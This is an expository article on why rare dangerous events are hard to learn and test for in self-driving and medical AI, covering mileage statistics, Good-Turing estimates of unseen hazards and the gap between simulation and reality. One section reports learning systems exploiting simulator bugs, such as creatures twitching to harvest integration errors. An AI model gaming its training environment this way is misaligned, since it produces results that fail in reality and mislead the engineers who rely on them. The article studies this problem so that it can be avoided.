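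Ten examples show that the event exists but cover few of its variations. If a tenth of these events happen at night and a tenth in rain, independently, ten million miles will yield on average one example at night, one in rain and 0.1 on rainy nights. The chance of getting no rainy-night example is about 90 percent. To collect a thousand examples across all conditions, the fleet would have to drive about a billion miles.

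Ordinary training makes the effect of this shortage worse. The National Academies committee explains that learning algorithms achieve a low average error by improving performance on common cases even when that worsens it on rare ones. If ten examples in a million show the dangerous event, a network can get all ten wrong and lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. Engineers can give rare examples more weight, but Ashmore and colleagues cite evidence that this can be ineffective when a deep network trains for a long time.

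### What failure-free miles can show

The formula for the chance of seeing no events also limits how high a failure rate could be when no failure has occurred. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is about exp(−*np*). The usual 95 percent confidence limit is the rate at which this chance would be only 5 percent:

exp(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

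After *n* miles without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied an equivalent formula to the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

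Measuring the rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. For a count of *x* random events, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. To reduce that margin to 20 percent, the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would have fewer fatal crashes per mile.

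When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In October 2026, the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that Waymo had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo has therefore passed the 275-million-mile minimum, but mileage alone doesn't establish that its fatality rate is lower than human drivers'. The minimum applies only if there are no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. At the 2013 human rate, 300 million miles would result in only about three deaths on average, so chance has a large effect on the count. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

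The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, whereas Waymo's total combines driving by many versions of its software. The national benchmark includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's published safety comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas.

Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the rule of three requires 3.9 million injury-free miles. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

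A fleet that drives 300 million miles should record about 300 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles, but only about three of one that happens once in 100 million. Even the largest driverless fleet will have few examples of the rarest dangers to train on, however good its safety record.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

The expected count *np* cannot be calculated for an event that nobody has thought of, because nobody knows its *p*. But a random sample contains evidence of how much it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the method with coloured balls drawn from an urn, where the aim is to estimate the combined probability of all the colours not yet drawn.

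To apply the method to driving, engineers would sort *n* recorded hazards into kinds and count the kinds that occurred exactly once (*f*₁). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind is *f*₁/*n*. If 60 of 1,000 recorded hazards are the only ones of their kind, about 6 percent of future hazards should be of kinds not yet recorded.

We can see why this works by removing a hazard from the collection at random and treating it as the next one to arrive. It will look new only if no other hazard of its kind remains, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* hazards.

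The algebra gives almost the same result. A kind with probability *p* occurs exactly once in *n* observations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The expected total probability of the unseen kinds is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, because a kind contributes its probability *p* only if it appears in none of the *n* observations. For each kind, the two terms differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 if the kind is rare. If the kind is common, both terms are tiny once the sample is large.

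*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) bounds the estimate's expected squared error at about 0.62/*n* for a collection of *n* hazards, whatever the true frequencies. The typical error is therefore up to 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 hazards and up to 0.8 for 10,000. This is precise enough to distinguish a collection that misses 6 percent of hazards from one that misses 20 percent, but not to show that only one hazard in a million is of an unseen kind.

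No such estimate is possible for a list of authored scenarios, because the author chooses how often each scenario appears. A list of 1,000 different scenarios has an *f*₁/*n* of 100 percent, and including each scenario twice lowers it to zero. Neither figure depends on what happens on the road. Staged trials have the same limitation.

The result also depends on how finely people categorize the observations. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that a database can reach full coverage if the categories are as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road". But if every small difference creates a new category, every observation is unique and the estimate is 100 percent.

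*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports that each time recordings from motion sensors worn by two people were sorted into more specific kinds, more of the data belonged to kinds with few examples. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78.

Pal and colleagues' medical example uses 275 hospital admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. About 95 percent of the admissions fell into groups with fewer than five cases, so a system trained on these records would have at most four examples of most conditions. They present this as a Good-Turing analysis but used the observed frequencies, which give every unseen diagnosis a probability of zero. The 95 percent figure therefore reflects how few examples there are of the diagnoses in the records, but doesn't account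 for diagnoses missing from them.

Engineers can also start from the rarest category they want to capture. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats the categories as coupons in the problem of how many random purchases it takes to complete a set. Suppose engineers want to record every category that makes up at least one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. There can be at most 1,000 such categories, and after *n* scenarios the chance of having missed any given one is at most exp(−*n*/1,000). The chance of having missed at least one of them is therefore at most 1,000 × exp(−*n*/1,000), which falls to 5 percent at about 9,900 scenarios. If engineers need only one particular category, about 3,000 scenarios are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent.

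Both methods assume that the observations are independent. If a fleet saves two clips of the same overturned lorry and counts them as separate sightings, that kind of hazard no longer counts as seen only once, and the estimate of what is missing falls even though the fleet has encountered nothing new. Both methods also assume that the frequencies stay the same. But the National Academies committee describes many safety-critical settings as open worlds, in which new kinds of vehicle or disease will appear even if the system stays within its operating domain.

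### Missing places, seasons and patients

More miles don't help if the fleet never drives where the event happens. Waymo says that the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, so its safety data contains almost nothing about driving in snow. For an event that requires snow, *p* is close to zero on those roads, and the fleet will almost certainly record no examples at any realistic mileage. A Good-Turing estimate from the same logs would show how many of Phoenix's hazards are missing, but it wouldn't apply to a snowy city like Minneapolis.

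*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* distinguishes "coverage", which concerns whether the scenarios in a database represent what is in the driving data, from "completeness", which includes whether the driving data contains everything relevant in the operating domain. A database can represent its recordings perfectly and still lack road users that never appeared in them.

In medicine, the National Academies committee says, the problem often appears when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital with a very different mix of patients. The adopting hospital may, for example, serve veterans or people from rural areas. Suppose the system makes errors on 2 percent of common cases and 20 percent of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1 percent of patients at the university hospital, the overall error rate there is 2.2 percent. At a hospital where they make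 up 30 percent, it is 7.4 percent.

Volunteers can skew a sample too. Ashmore and colleagues note that it is not unusual for volunteer data to come mostly from people between 20 and 40. This imbalance is easy to detect if someone recorded the participants' ages, but Ashmore and colleagues consider its effect on a model's behaviour an open problem. Once developers know which groups or conditions are missing, they can add simulated examples of them during training.

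### Consequences of actions that nobody took

A driving log records the outcome of only one action, the one the driver took. If the driver braked for a van pulling out, the log can't show whether swerving would have been safer.

Recoveries from drifting out of the lane, already scarce in logs, become even scarcer if a company hires better drivers to collect its data.

A larger log solves only part of this problem. In thousands of recordings of vans pulling out, some drivers will have braked and others swerved, so engineers can compare the results. But the drivers who swerved may have done so because the next lane was empty. A system that learns from these recordings that swerving usually ends well could swerve into an occupied lane. Medical records can mislead in the same way if surgeons operate mainly on patients who are fit enough to do well.

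Xu and colleagues used human judgement to supply some of the missing information. For part of the Waymo dataset, experts rated three possible five-second paths for the car on a scale from 0 to 10. A test based on these ratings can accept several reasonable responses, including ones the original driver didn't choose, such as leaving the road slightly to avoid a falling scooter. But the rating of a path that no car drove is an opinion about what would have happened, much like the colours doctors assigned to Watson's treatments.

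The same gap affects some of the most valuable recordings from road tests. A test driver who expects a crash takes over, so the record of the software's driving usually ends just before the failure. Kalra and Paddock explain that developers can analyse the incident afterwards to assess what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. To do that, developers have to model how the car and the people around it would have moved if the driver had not taken over.

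## How simulation differs from reality and how the difference is measured

If a test driver takes over just before a crash, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software continue driving. Whether they can trust the result depends on the fidelity gap, the difference between the simulator and reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this gap can mislead. False confidence arises when the simulator is less demanding than reality, so a system that fails on the road passes in simulation and the danger goes undiscovered. A false alarm is a failure that happens only in the simulator, which leads engineers to spend time on a fault their system doesn't have.

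Both errors have counterparts in training. If stopping is always easy in the simulator, nothing in training teaches a network to brake early. A network may also learn a habit that is useless or harmful on the road because it was trained to handle a problem found only in the simulator.

### Six layers of the gap

Appearance is how surfaces, light and weather look in an image. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, cite a comparison of SHIFT, a large simulated driving dataset, with BDD100K, a real one. Object detectors scored best under overcast skies in the real images but in clear weather in the simulated ones. Engineers who had only the simulated scores might therefore put too little effort into improving detection in clear weather.

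Sensors add errors, such as noise. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested neural networks that steer a toy-sized electric car and a simulated copy of it. In 36 tests they added a pattern to the camera images, computed to push the steering to one side, either throughout the drive or only near a bend. The pattern did more harm in simulation in 16 tests and was equally harmful or equally harmless in both settings in the other 20. Stocco and colleagues think noise in the real images disrupted the pattern, whereas the simulator's clean pixels were easier to manipulate. A simulator without realistic noise can thus make a network look more fragile than it is.

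Simulated scenes can differ from real ones in content because their authors leave things out. For their tests, Fokkinga and colleagues rebuilt a Dutch road junction in a game engine and placed vehicles at random along its lanes. They used 27 vehicle types, counting colour variations, and left out buses because the real recordings contained very few. Missing every bus would therefore not lower a detector's score on this test, and a network trained on the same images would have no examples of buses to learn from. Random placement also does not reproduce the queues that form at red lights.

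Simulated road users may behave unrealistically even when they look realistic. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) tests driving software by putting another car on a collision course with the car it controls. The other car follows a fixed path whatever the software does. This is reasonable for a crash test, and official European tests do the same, but a network trained in such traffic would learn that other drivers never brake or make room.

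A gap in vehicle dynamics means that the simulated and real cars respond differently to the same command. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent identical steering commands to a small real car and its simulated copy. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions. The real car's average radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left, probably because its steering was lopsided and the simulator's settings matched only the right turns. A controller trained in this simulator would make the real car run wide on left-hand bends.

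A simulator can leave out the delay between a network's command and the car's response. On Stocco and colleagues' real car, the motor and steering took time to react, but their simulator had no such delay. At the car's top speed of 1.4 metres per second, a delay of one camera frame (1/21 of a second) means almost 7 centimetres of travel on a track 52 centimetres wide. The real cars made sharper and more frequent steering corrections than the simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest delay as one explanation, along with noisier images.

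The size of the gap also depends on what the system is doing. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes a family of methods based on the hypothesis that simulators are accurate for slow, stable gaits and inaccurate for highly dynamic ones. The survey notes that no simulator at the time provided an estimate of its own accuracy, so a learning algorithm gets no signal from the simulator when its search moves into a region where the simulator is wrong.

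### How learning exploits a simulator's errors

A training algorithm uses any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns that exist only in the simulator. If the software draws every pedestrian with slightly sharper edges than the background, a network can learn to identify pedestrians by those edges. It will score well on new images from the same simulator, because they contain the same artefact, but may miss pedestrians in real images.

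A simulator's inaccuracies are a worse problem when a program learns by trial and error, because it can learn to exploit them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this "simulation optimization bias" in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, and note that the resulting behaviour can damage a real robot.

This bias can appear even if the simulator's errors are random and favour no particular behaviour. Suppose 1,000 candidate gaits would carry a robot equally far in reality, and the simulated distances have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The gait with the highest simulated score is then the one whose distance is most overestimated, on average by about 32 centimetres.

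*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a bug in a simulator that researchers used to evolve creatures that could move. A program repeatedly kept the creatures that moved best and varied them. The simulator used the Euler method, which divides time into short steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This worked for typical motion, but errors accumulated in fast motion. Some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts.

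A limb swinging on a frictionless spring shows why fast motion is vulnerable. Its energy should stay constant. If *x* is its position, *v* its velocity, ω its angular frequency and *h* the length of a time step, the Euler method computes

new *x* = *x* + *hv*, and new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*.

The energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*². Substituting the new values gives (1 + ω²*h*²)(*v*² + ω²*x*²), so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)². With 1,000 steps per second, a limb that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second, while one that swings ten times a second ends each second with about 51 times the energy it started with.

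Creatures evolved to jump also exploited a flaw in the collision code. After the researchers fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics. Another simulator described in the same collection saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Its creatures evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave them longer time steps and therefore larger errors to exploit.

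These bugs were easy to notice because the creatures moved absurdly. A simulated gait can also lose most of its performance on a real robot without any such clue. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers optimised a four-legged robot's gait only in simulation. The simulated robot covered 1.29 metres in ten seconds, and the real one covered 0.41 metres. When the search also used a few trials on the real robot to favour gaits that behaved similarly in simulation and reality, it found one that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality.

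### Comparing images and point clouds

The most direct way to measure the difference is to compare what simulated and real sensors record. For cameras, a common measure is the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small patches of two images. Identical images score 1. In work by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulated images with obstacles in view scored only 0.21 against real images from the same position.

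For depth sensors, researchers can measure how far each simulated point lies from the corresponding real one. The simulated depth data in the same experiment was off by 10 centimetres on average, but its largest errors averaged about a metre. Errors that large would be a problem if they fell on an obstacle, even though the overall average is small.

Image scores also don't reliably measure the differences that affect a detector. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall takes up about 0.05 percent of a high-definition image, so a simulator could omit the pedestrian with hardly any effect on a score averaged over the whole image. A different wall colour, however, could lower the score without affecting a pedestrian detector. Neural networks can also respond strongly to changes that people can't see. One network mistook a school bus for an ostrich after such a change.

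Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, call pixel similarity "neither necessary nor sufficient" for judging whether two videos show the same event. Two videos can have different textures and still show a car cutting in from the same side at the same moment. Videos that look nearly identical can differ in who goes first.

### Comparing a model's outputs on matched inputs

The next level of measurement compares the same model's outputs on real and simulated versions of one scene. The scenes have to match, or a difference in difficulty will look like a difference in realism. The comparison between SHIFT and BDD100K had this flaw, since the two datasets show different streets. Fokkinga and colleagues avoided SHIFT for that reason and used their own junction and a published virtual copy of five drives from KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. They concluded that simulations can approximate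 a detector's real performance, but that without a large set of labelled real images it remains hard to tell whether a given simulation does. Having such a set would also reduce the need for the simulation.

Reconstructions from real recordings do well at this level. Ljungbergh and colleagues rebuilt 14 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset of city driving, using a technique that stores each scene in a neural network instead of in ellipsoids. They then ran two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, on the original and rebuilt images. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on the original images and 0.489 on the rebuilt ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. Over a three-second horizon, UniAD's planned path was on average 1.16 metres from the human driver's with the original images and 1.24 metres with the rebuilt ones.

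This gap is much smaller than the crude images of the small-car experiment would suggest, but the comparison was also easier. The virtual camera followed the route that the real car had driven, where reconstructions are at their best, and the scores excluded pedestrians, which the software couldn't render. The path scores also compare each plan with the human driver's path, not with the plan made from the other set of images, so two plans equally far from the human's path but on opposite sides of it could get the same score.

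These recorded drives contained no collisions, and the networks' good scores on them did not predict how they would handle one. Ljungbergh and colleagues edited the scenes to put another car in the way, then ran each edited scene 100 times with the networks controlling the simulated vehicle. When the obstacle was a stationary car, UniAD's network crashed in 87.8 percent of runs on its own and in 34.8 percent with the step UniAD normally adds, which adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. A simple rule that braked whenever UniAD detected something less than two seconds ahead crashed in 9.6 percent.

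The braking rule's result is good evidence that poor images didn't cause most of UniAD's crashes. If the network had failed to detect the stationary car, the rule would have failed too. But nobody staged these collisions with a real car, so the crash rates remain unchecked. The simulated vehicle had no steering delay, friction or suspension, and the software couldn't render rain. Very close objects, which matter most in the last moments before a crash, sometimes looked distorted.

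Feng and colleagues took AI-generated videos of two dangerous events, a car cutting in and a vulnerable road user crossing, and recreated both events in the simulator CARLA and then on a closed proving ground. They used all the videos to test three AI models that describe a scene in words and plan a path. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the models averaged higher in simulation than on real footage for the cut-in (0.340 versus 0.275), but lower in simulation for the crossing (0.243 versus 0.374).

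One of the models, Alpamayo-R1, planned an acceptable path at all nine sampled moments of the simulated cut-in and at four of nine in the real one. At the crossing, it did so at two of nine in both. With two events and nine moments per video, chance or a quirk of one recording could explain much of this. Still, the simulation was easier than the real recording for one event and harder for the other, which is a reason not to correct simulated scores by a fixed percentage.

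### Comparing behaviour and failures

Outputs that nearly agree between simulation and reality can still lead to different paths once they steer a vehicle. In the simple vehicle model that Ljungbergh and colleagues use, a car with wheelbase *L* and steering angle δ follows a circle of radius *L*/tan δ. If the wheelbase is 2.8 metres and the steering is off by 0.2 degrees, a car that should go straight follows a circle of radius about 800 metres. After 50 metres it is 1.6 metres to one side, enough to take it out of its lane on many roads, unless later steering corrects the error.

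Engineers therefore also compare whole drives. One measure of the difference between two paths is the Fréchet distance. If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, with neither ever turning back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end. Engineers can also compare which tests the system passes and fails in simulation and in reality.

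In 2021, Stocco and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality for complete driving systems, and they describe their study as the first to do so with a real electric vehicle. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 laps with the real car. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

The steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between simulation and the real world, but the cars' positions on the track did. The steering comparison covered only how often each angle occurred. A car that starts turning slightly late at each bend can use the same angles as one that turns on time, yet follow a different path. Comparing only the steering angles would therefore have made the simulator seem faithful.

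The researchers then degraded the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and noise at five strengths each. With three network designs, this gave 285 pairs of tests. Each test received a severity score based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed. The score was the same in simulation and on the real car for 165 pairs, worse on the real car for 76 and worse in simulation for 44. Among 86 tests that the simulated cars passed, the real car failed 25, so about 29 percent of the simulated passes gave false confidence.

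Stocco and colleagues also found that the network's uncertainty in simulation helped identify the hidden failures. They measured uncertainty by running each image through the network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and calculating the spread of the resulting steering angles. If they had repeated on the real car only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have run 42 of the 86 tests and found 21 of the 25 hidden failures.

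The study's main weakness is that different networks drove the simulated and real cars, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks' training rather than from the simulator.

### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi and colleagues removed that weakness by using the same driving software everywhere. Their real car was again a small electric one, with a camera and a depth sensor, on an indoor track measuring 4 by 4 metres. Overhead cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre. They ran it in four settings:

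- In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual.
- With the vehicle in the loop, the real car drove around the real track, but the software received simulated sensor data rendered from the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the real car used its real sensors, and the researchers inserted virtual objects into the sensor data.
- In the real world, nothing was virtual.

The study tested two kinds of driving software. The end-to-end driver was a single neural network that turned camera images into driving commands, trained on nearly 180,000 real images of human driving on this track. The modular driver found obstacles by grouping nearby points from the depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it.

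In the easier test, two obstacles stood on straight sections, leaving the car plenty of time to react. In the harder one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. A final test took place in a room new to the network, with a different floor, thinner lane markings, no centre line and a busier background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Driver and test | Failures in simulation | With vehicle in the loop | In mixed reality | In the real world |
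|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easier | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The end-to-end driver's five failures in simulation on the harder test were false alarms. Putting a real car in the loop didn't help, so the simulated car's handling can't have been the main cause. Replacing the simulated images with real ones that contained virtual obstacles eliminated the failures, which suggests the images were the cause. This change also raised the structural similarity score from 0.21 to 0.93, but a rise was almost inevitable because most of each mixed image was real. The same crude rendering did no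 harm in the easier test, so an image score alone would not have shown which test result to distrust.

The modular driver's results in simulation gave false confidence. On the real track, obstacles near the bend appeared late in the depth data, and the software sometimes didn't detect them in time. The simulator's ideal data did not reproduce this problem. To confirm the cause, the researchers bypassed detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The driver then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, and the Fréchet distance between simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

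With the vehicle in the loop, the modular driver failed twice, but at a different obstacle and on a different stretch of track from the real failures. An engineer who fixed those two failures would not have been addressing the real ones, even though the failure count alone makes this setting look halfway realistic.

In the new room, the simulation had the opposite error for the end-to-end driver, making it look better than it was. The real car covered on average only 37 percent of the track before it failed, while the simulated car completed every run. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static visuals hid how different the room looked to the network. The mixed-reality runs support this, because all three failures recurred with real images. The modular driver had no trouble because it relied on depth, not on the room's appearance.

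The same simulator therefore produced a false alarm about the network in one room and false confidence about it in another. This is evidence against calling a simulator realistic or unrealistic in general, or consistently too harsh or too lenient. The relevant gap between simulation and reality depends on the combination of simulator, driving software and situation.

Each comparison used few runs. If the setting made no difference, the end-to-end driver's five failures in ten runs would all occur in simulation by chance one time in 252. The corresponding probability is one in 26 for the modular driver's four failures in 16 runs and one in 20 for the three failures in the new room. The evidence for the causes is stronger than these probabilities alone, because mixed reality reproduced the real outcome in every test and the bypass experiment isolated detection as the problem. But the real failure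 rate of 4 in 8 is a rough estimate, especially because the researchers kept running tests until the real car had succeeded at least four times.

The small-scale setup also limits the conclusions. The car drove slowly on two simple tracks, and it lacks the suspension and weight distribution of a full-size vehicle. The researchers found that the sensor data mattered more than the car's handling, but handling could matter more for a heavy car braking on a wet motorway. They say the gap may also have been exaggerated because their simulator was not photorealistic. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

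### How far researchers trace the gap

Few studies trace how a difference between simulated and real sensor data affects the outcome of a test. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality in tests of automated driving. It sorted the main measurements into four families: 107 studies compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies reported measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three and three from all four. No measurement was reported in 23 studies.

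Even the 61 studies don't necessarily connect their measurements. A study can report that its images became more realistic and its car crashed less often without showing that the images caused the improvement. To show that, researchers have to change one layer at a time, as the small-car experiment did. Researchers also give some layers less attention than others. Of the 179 studies that try to reduce the gap, only two model the delays of computing hardware. The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so companies may have done more than it shows.

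Leaving delay out of a simulation is risky because a small timing error can reverse a test result. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds. If a simulator omits a delay of that length, a car that stops half a metre short of a pedestrian in simulation would hit the pedestrian on the road. A car that stops ten metres short in simulation would still stop in time.

Lambertenghi and colleagues want benchmarks that test the same software on the same scenario in simulation and in reality, with separate results for routine cases and for cases that barely pass or fail. They also ask researchers to publish four counts: passes in both simulation and reality, failures in both, false alarms (failures only in simulation) and false confidence (failures only in reality). A single agreement rate can hide the dangerous errors. If simulation and reality agree on 95 of 100 tests,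 the other five could all be false alarms or all be crashes that the simulator missed.

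## Modelling that makes simulated data useful in the real world

Developers can make a simulator more accurate, train the system to tolerate the simulator's errors, or do both. Either way, they first have to find out which layer of the fidelity gap is causing the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the hypothetical example of a fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots grip the handles properly, but the drawers stick. Engineers rebuild the kitchen in a simulator, where the robot reaches for the handle in the same way and opens the drawer easily. The error is therefore probably in the simulated drawer, and better images of the kitchen would not help. When the engineers pull the real drawers with a force-sensing gripper, they find a soft-close damper and a catch that were missing from the simulation.

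### Calibration

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's settings until its output matches real measurements. Engineers record how the real system responds to known commands, replay the same commands in the simulator and compare the responses. If yᵢ is the i-th real measurement and sᵢ(ξ) is the simulator's prediction with settings ξ, a common method is to choose the ξ that minimises the sum of (yᵢ − sᵢ(ξ))² over all measurements.

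A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). If a test car travelling at 20 metres per second stops 33.1 metres after the braking command, a simulator that uses this formula matches the measurement when μ is about 0.62.

But suppose the real friction is 0.7 and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. At 20 metres per second, the car then travels 4 metres before it starts to slow and 29.1 metres while braking, for the same total of 33.1 metres. The calibrated simulator is therefore right only at that speed. At 10 metres per second, it predicts a stopping distance of 8.3 metres, but the real car takes 9.3.

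Adding a delay *t* to the simulator makes the correct answer possible, but the one measurement cannot identify it. A friction of 0.7 with a delay of 0.2 seconds gives 33.1 metres, and so does a friction of 0.8 with a delay of 0.38 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the two combinations predict 71.5 and 68.7 metres. Repeating the test at 20 metres per second would reduce the measurement error but would never separate them. Testing at another speed would, because the stopping distance *d* satisfies

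*d*/*v* = *t* + *v*/(2μ*g*).

This is a straight line in *v*. Its value at zero speed gives the delay and its slope gives the friction, so two points are enough to determine both.

*Physical AI* notes that different combinations of a robot's motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical movements, and that a grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction. Calibration tests therefore have to trigger the effects that matter, for example with fast reversals to expose motor delays or controlled pushes to expose friction.

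When the ambiguity remains, engineers can keep every combination that fits instead of picking one. Bayes' rule gives each setting a probability:

p(ξ | data) ∝ p(data | ξ) × p(ξ),

where p(ξ) expresses what engineers knew beforehand, such as the range on a tyre maker's datasheet, and p(data | ξ) is how well the simulator reproduces the measurements with that setting. In the braking example, the result would be a narrow ridge of friction and delay values that all predict about 33 metres.

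Engineers choose a simulator's settings to fit measured data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. They need to check it against new measurements. A simulator fitted to one controller's behaviour can also be wrong in situations that controller never enters but its successor will.

### Residual models

Tuning a simulator's parameters can't correct errors caused by mechanisms the simulator doesn't model. A residual model learns the remaining difference between simulation and reality from real runs, even when the cause is unknown.

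In the braking example, a simulator with a friction of 0.62 and no delay predicts a distance 1 metre too short at 10 metres per second, correct at 20, and 3 metres too long at 30. A model fitted to these errors would find the correction 0.2*v* − 0.01*v*². Adding it to the simulator's output gives the right distance at every speed on that road.

The correction can still fail on another road. If that road has half the grip and engineers halve the simulator's friction, the correction needed at 30 metres per second is −12 metres, but the residual model still supplies −3. The simulator then predicts a stopping distance of 146 metres instead of 137. On a road with more grip than the test road, the same correction would make the simulated car stop too soon. The residual model was compensating for a friction error that calibration should have fixed. *Physical AI* recommends testing learned corrections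 at speeds, loads and contact points outside the data used to fit them, since such tests expose this kind of error.

The monograph describes ASAP, a method for humanoid robots that corrects the commands given to the simulated robot instead of the outcome the simulator predicts. Researchers train a controller in simulation, run it on the real robot and record how the robot moves. They then train a network to make small changes to the commands in the simulator so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, and train the controller further in this corrected simulator. In tests that included a real robot, controllers trained with ASAP followed agile movements more accurately than those trained with calibration alone, domain randomisation or a learned correction to the simulator's physics.

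If the simulator is a neural network, real runs can be used to retrain it. In the VLAW system, a robot's real runs improve a video world model, which then generates practice runs for the robot. The robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. The gain over training the robot only on its successful real runs was 11.6 percent, which is a better measure of the world model's contribution.

### Domain randomisation

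Unlike calibration and residual models, domain randomisation can in principle work without measurements from the real system, because it varies the simulator's settings so widely that reality looks like one more variation. Researchers had trained robot controllers with varied friction and flown a small drone using a network trained on varied simulated corridors. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) then showed in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that the method could also work for a task requiring precision.

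In one study, researchers trained networks to locate simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. The simulated training images did not look realistic. Every surface had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, and the lights, the camera position and up to ten other objects on the table also varied between images. The networks' average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

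Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomisation to see which mattered. Without other objects in the training images, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Accuracy also fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. Random image noise made almost no difference.

In general, the training algorithm looks for network parameters θ that minimise

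E over ξ ~ p of L(θ; ξ),

where L(θ; ξ) is the network's loss on data simulated with settings ξ, p is the distribution of settings that the engineers chose, and E is the average over that distribution. In practice, the simulator draws new settings for each image or each practice run.

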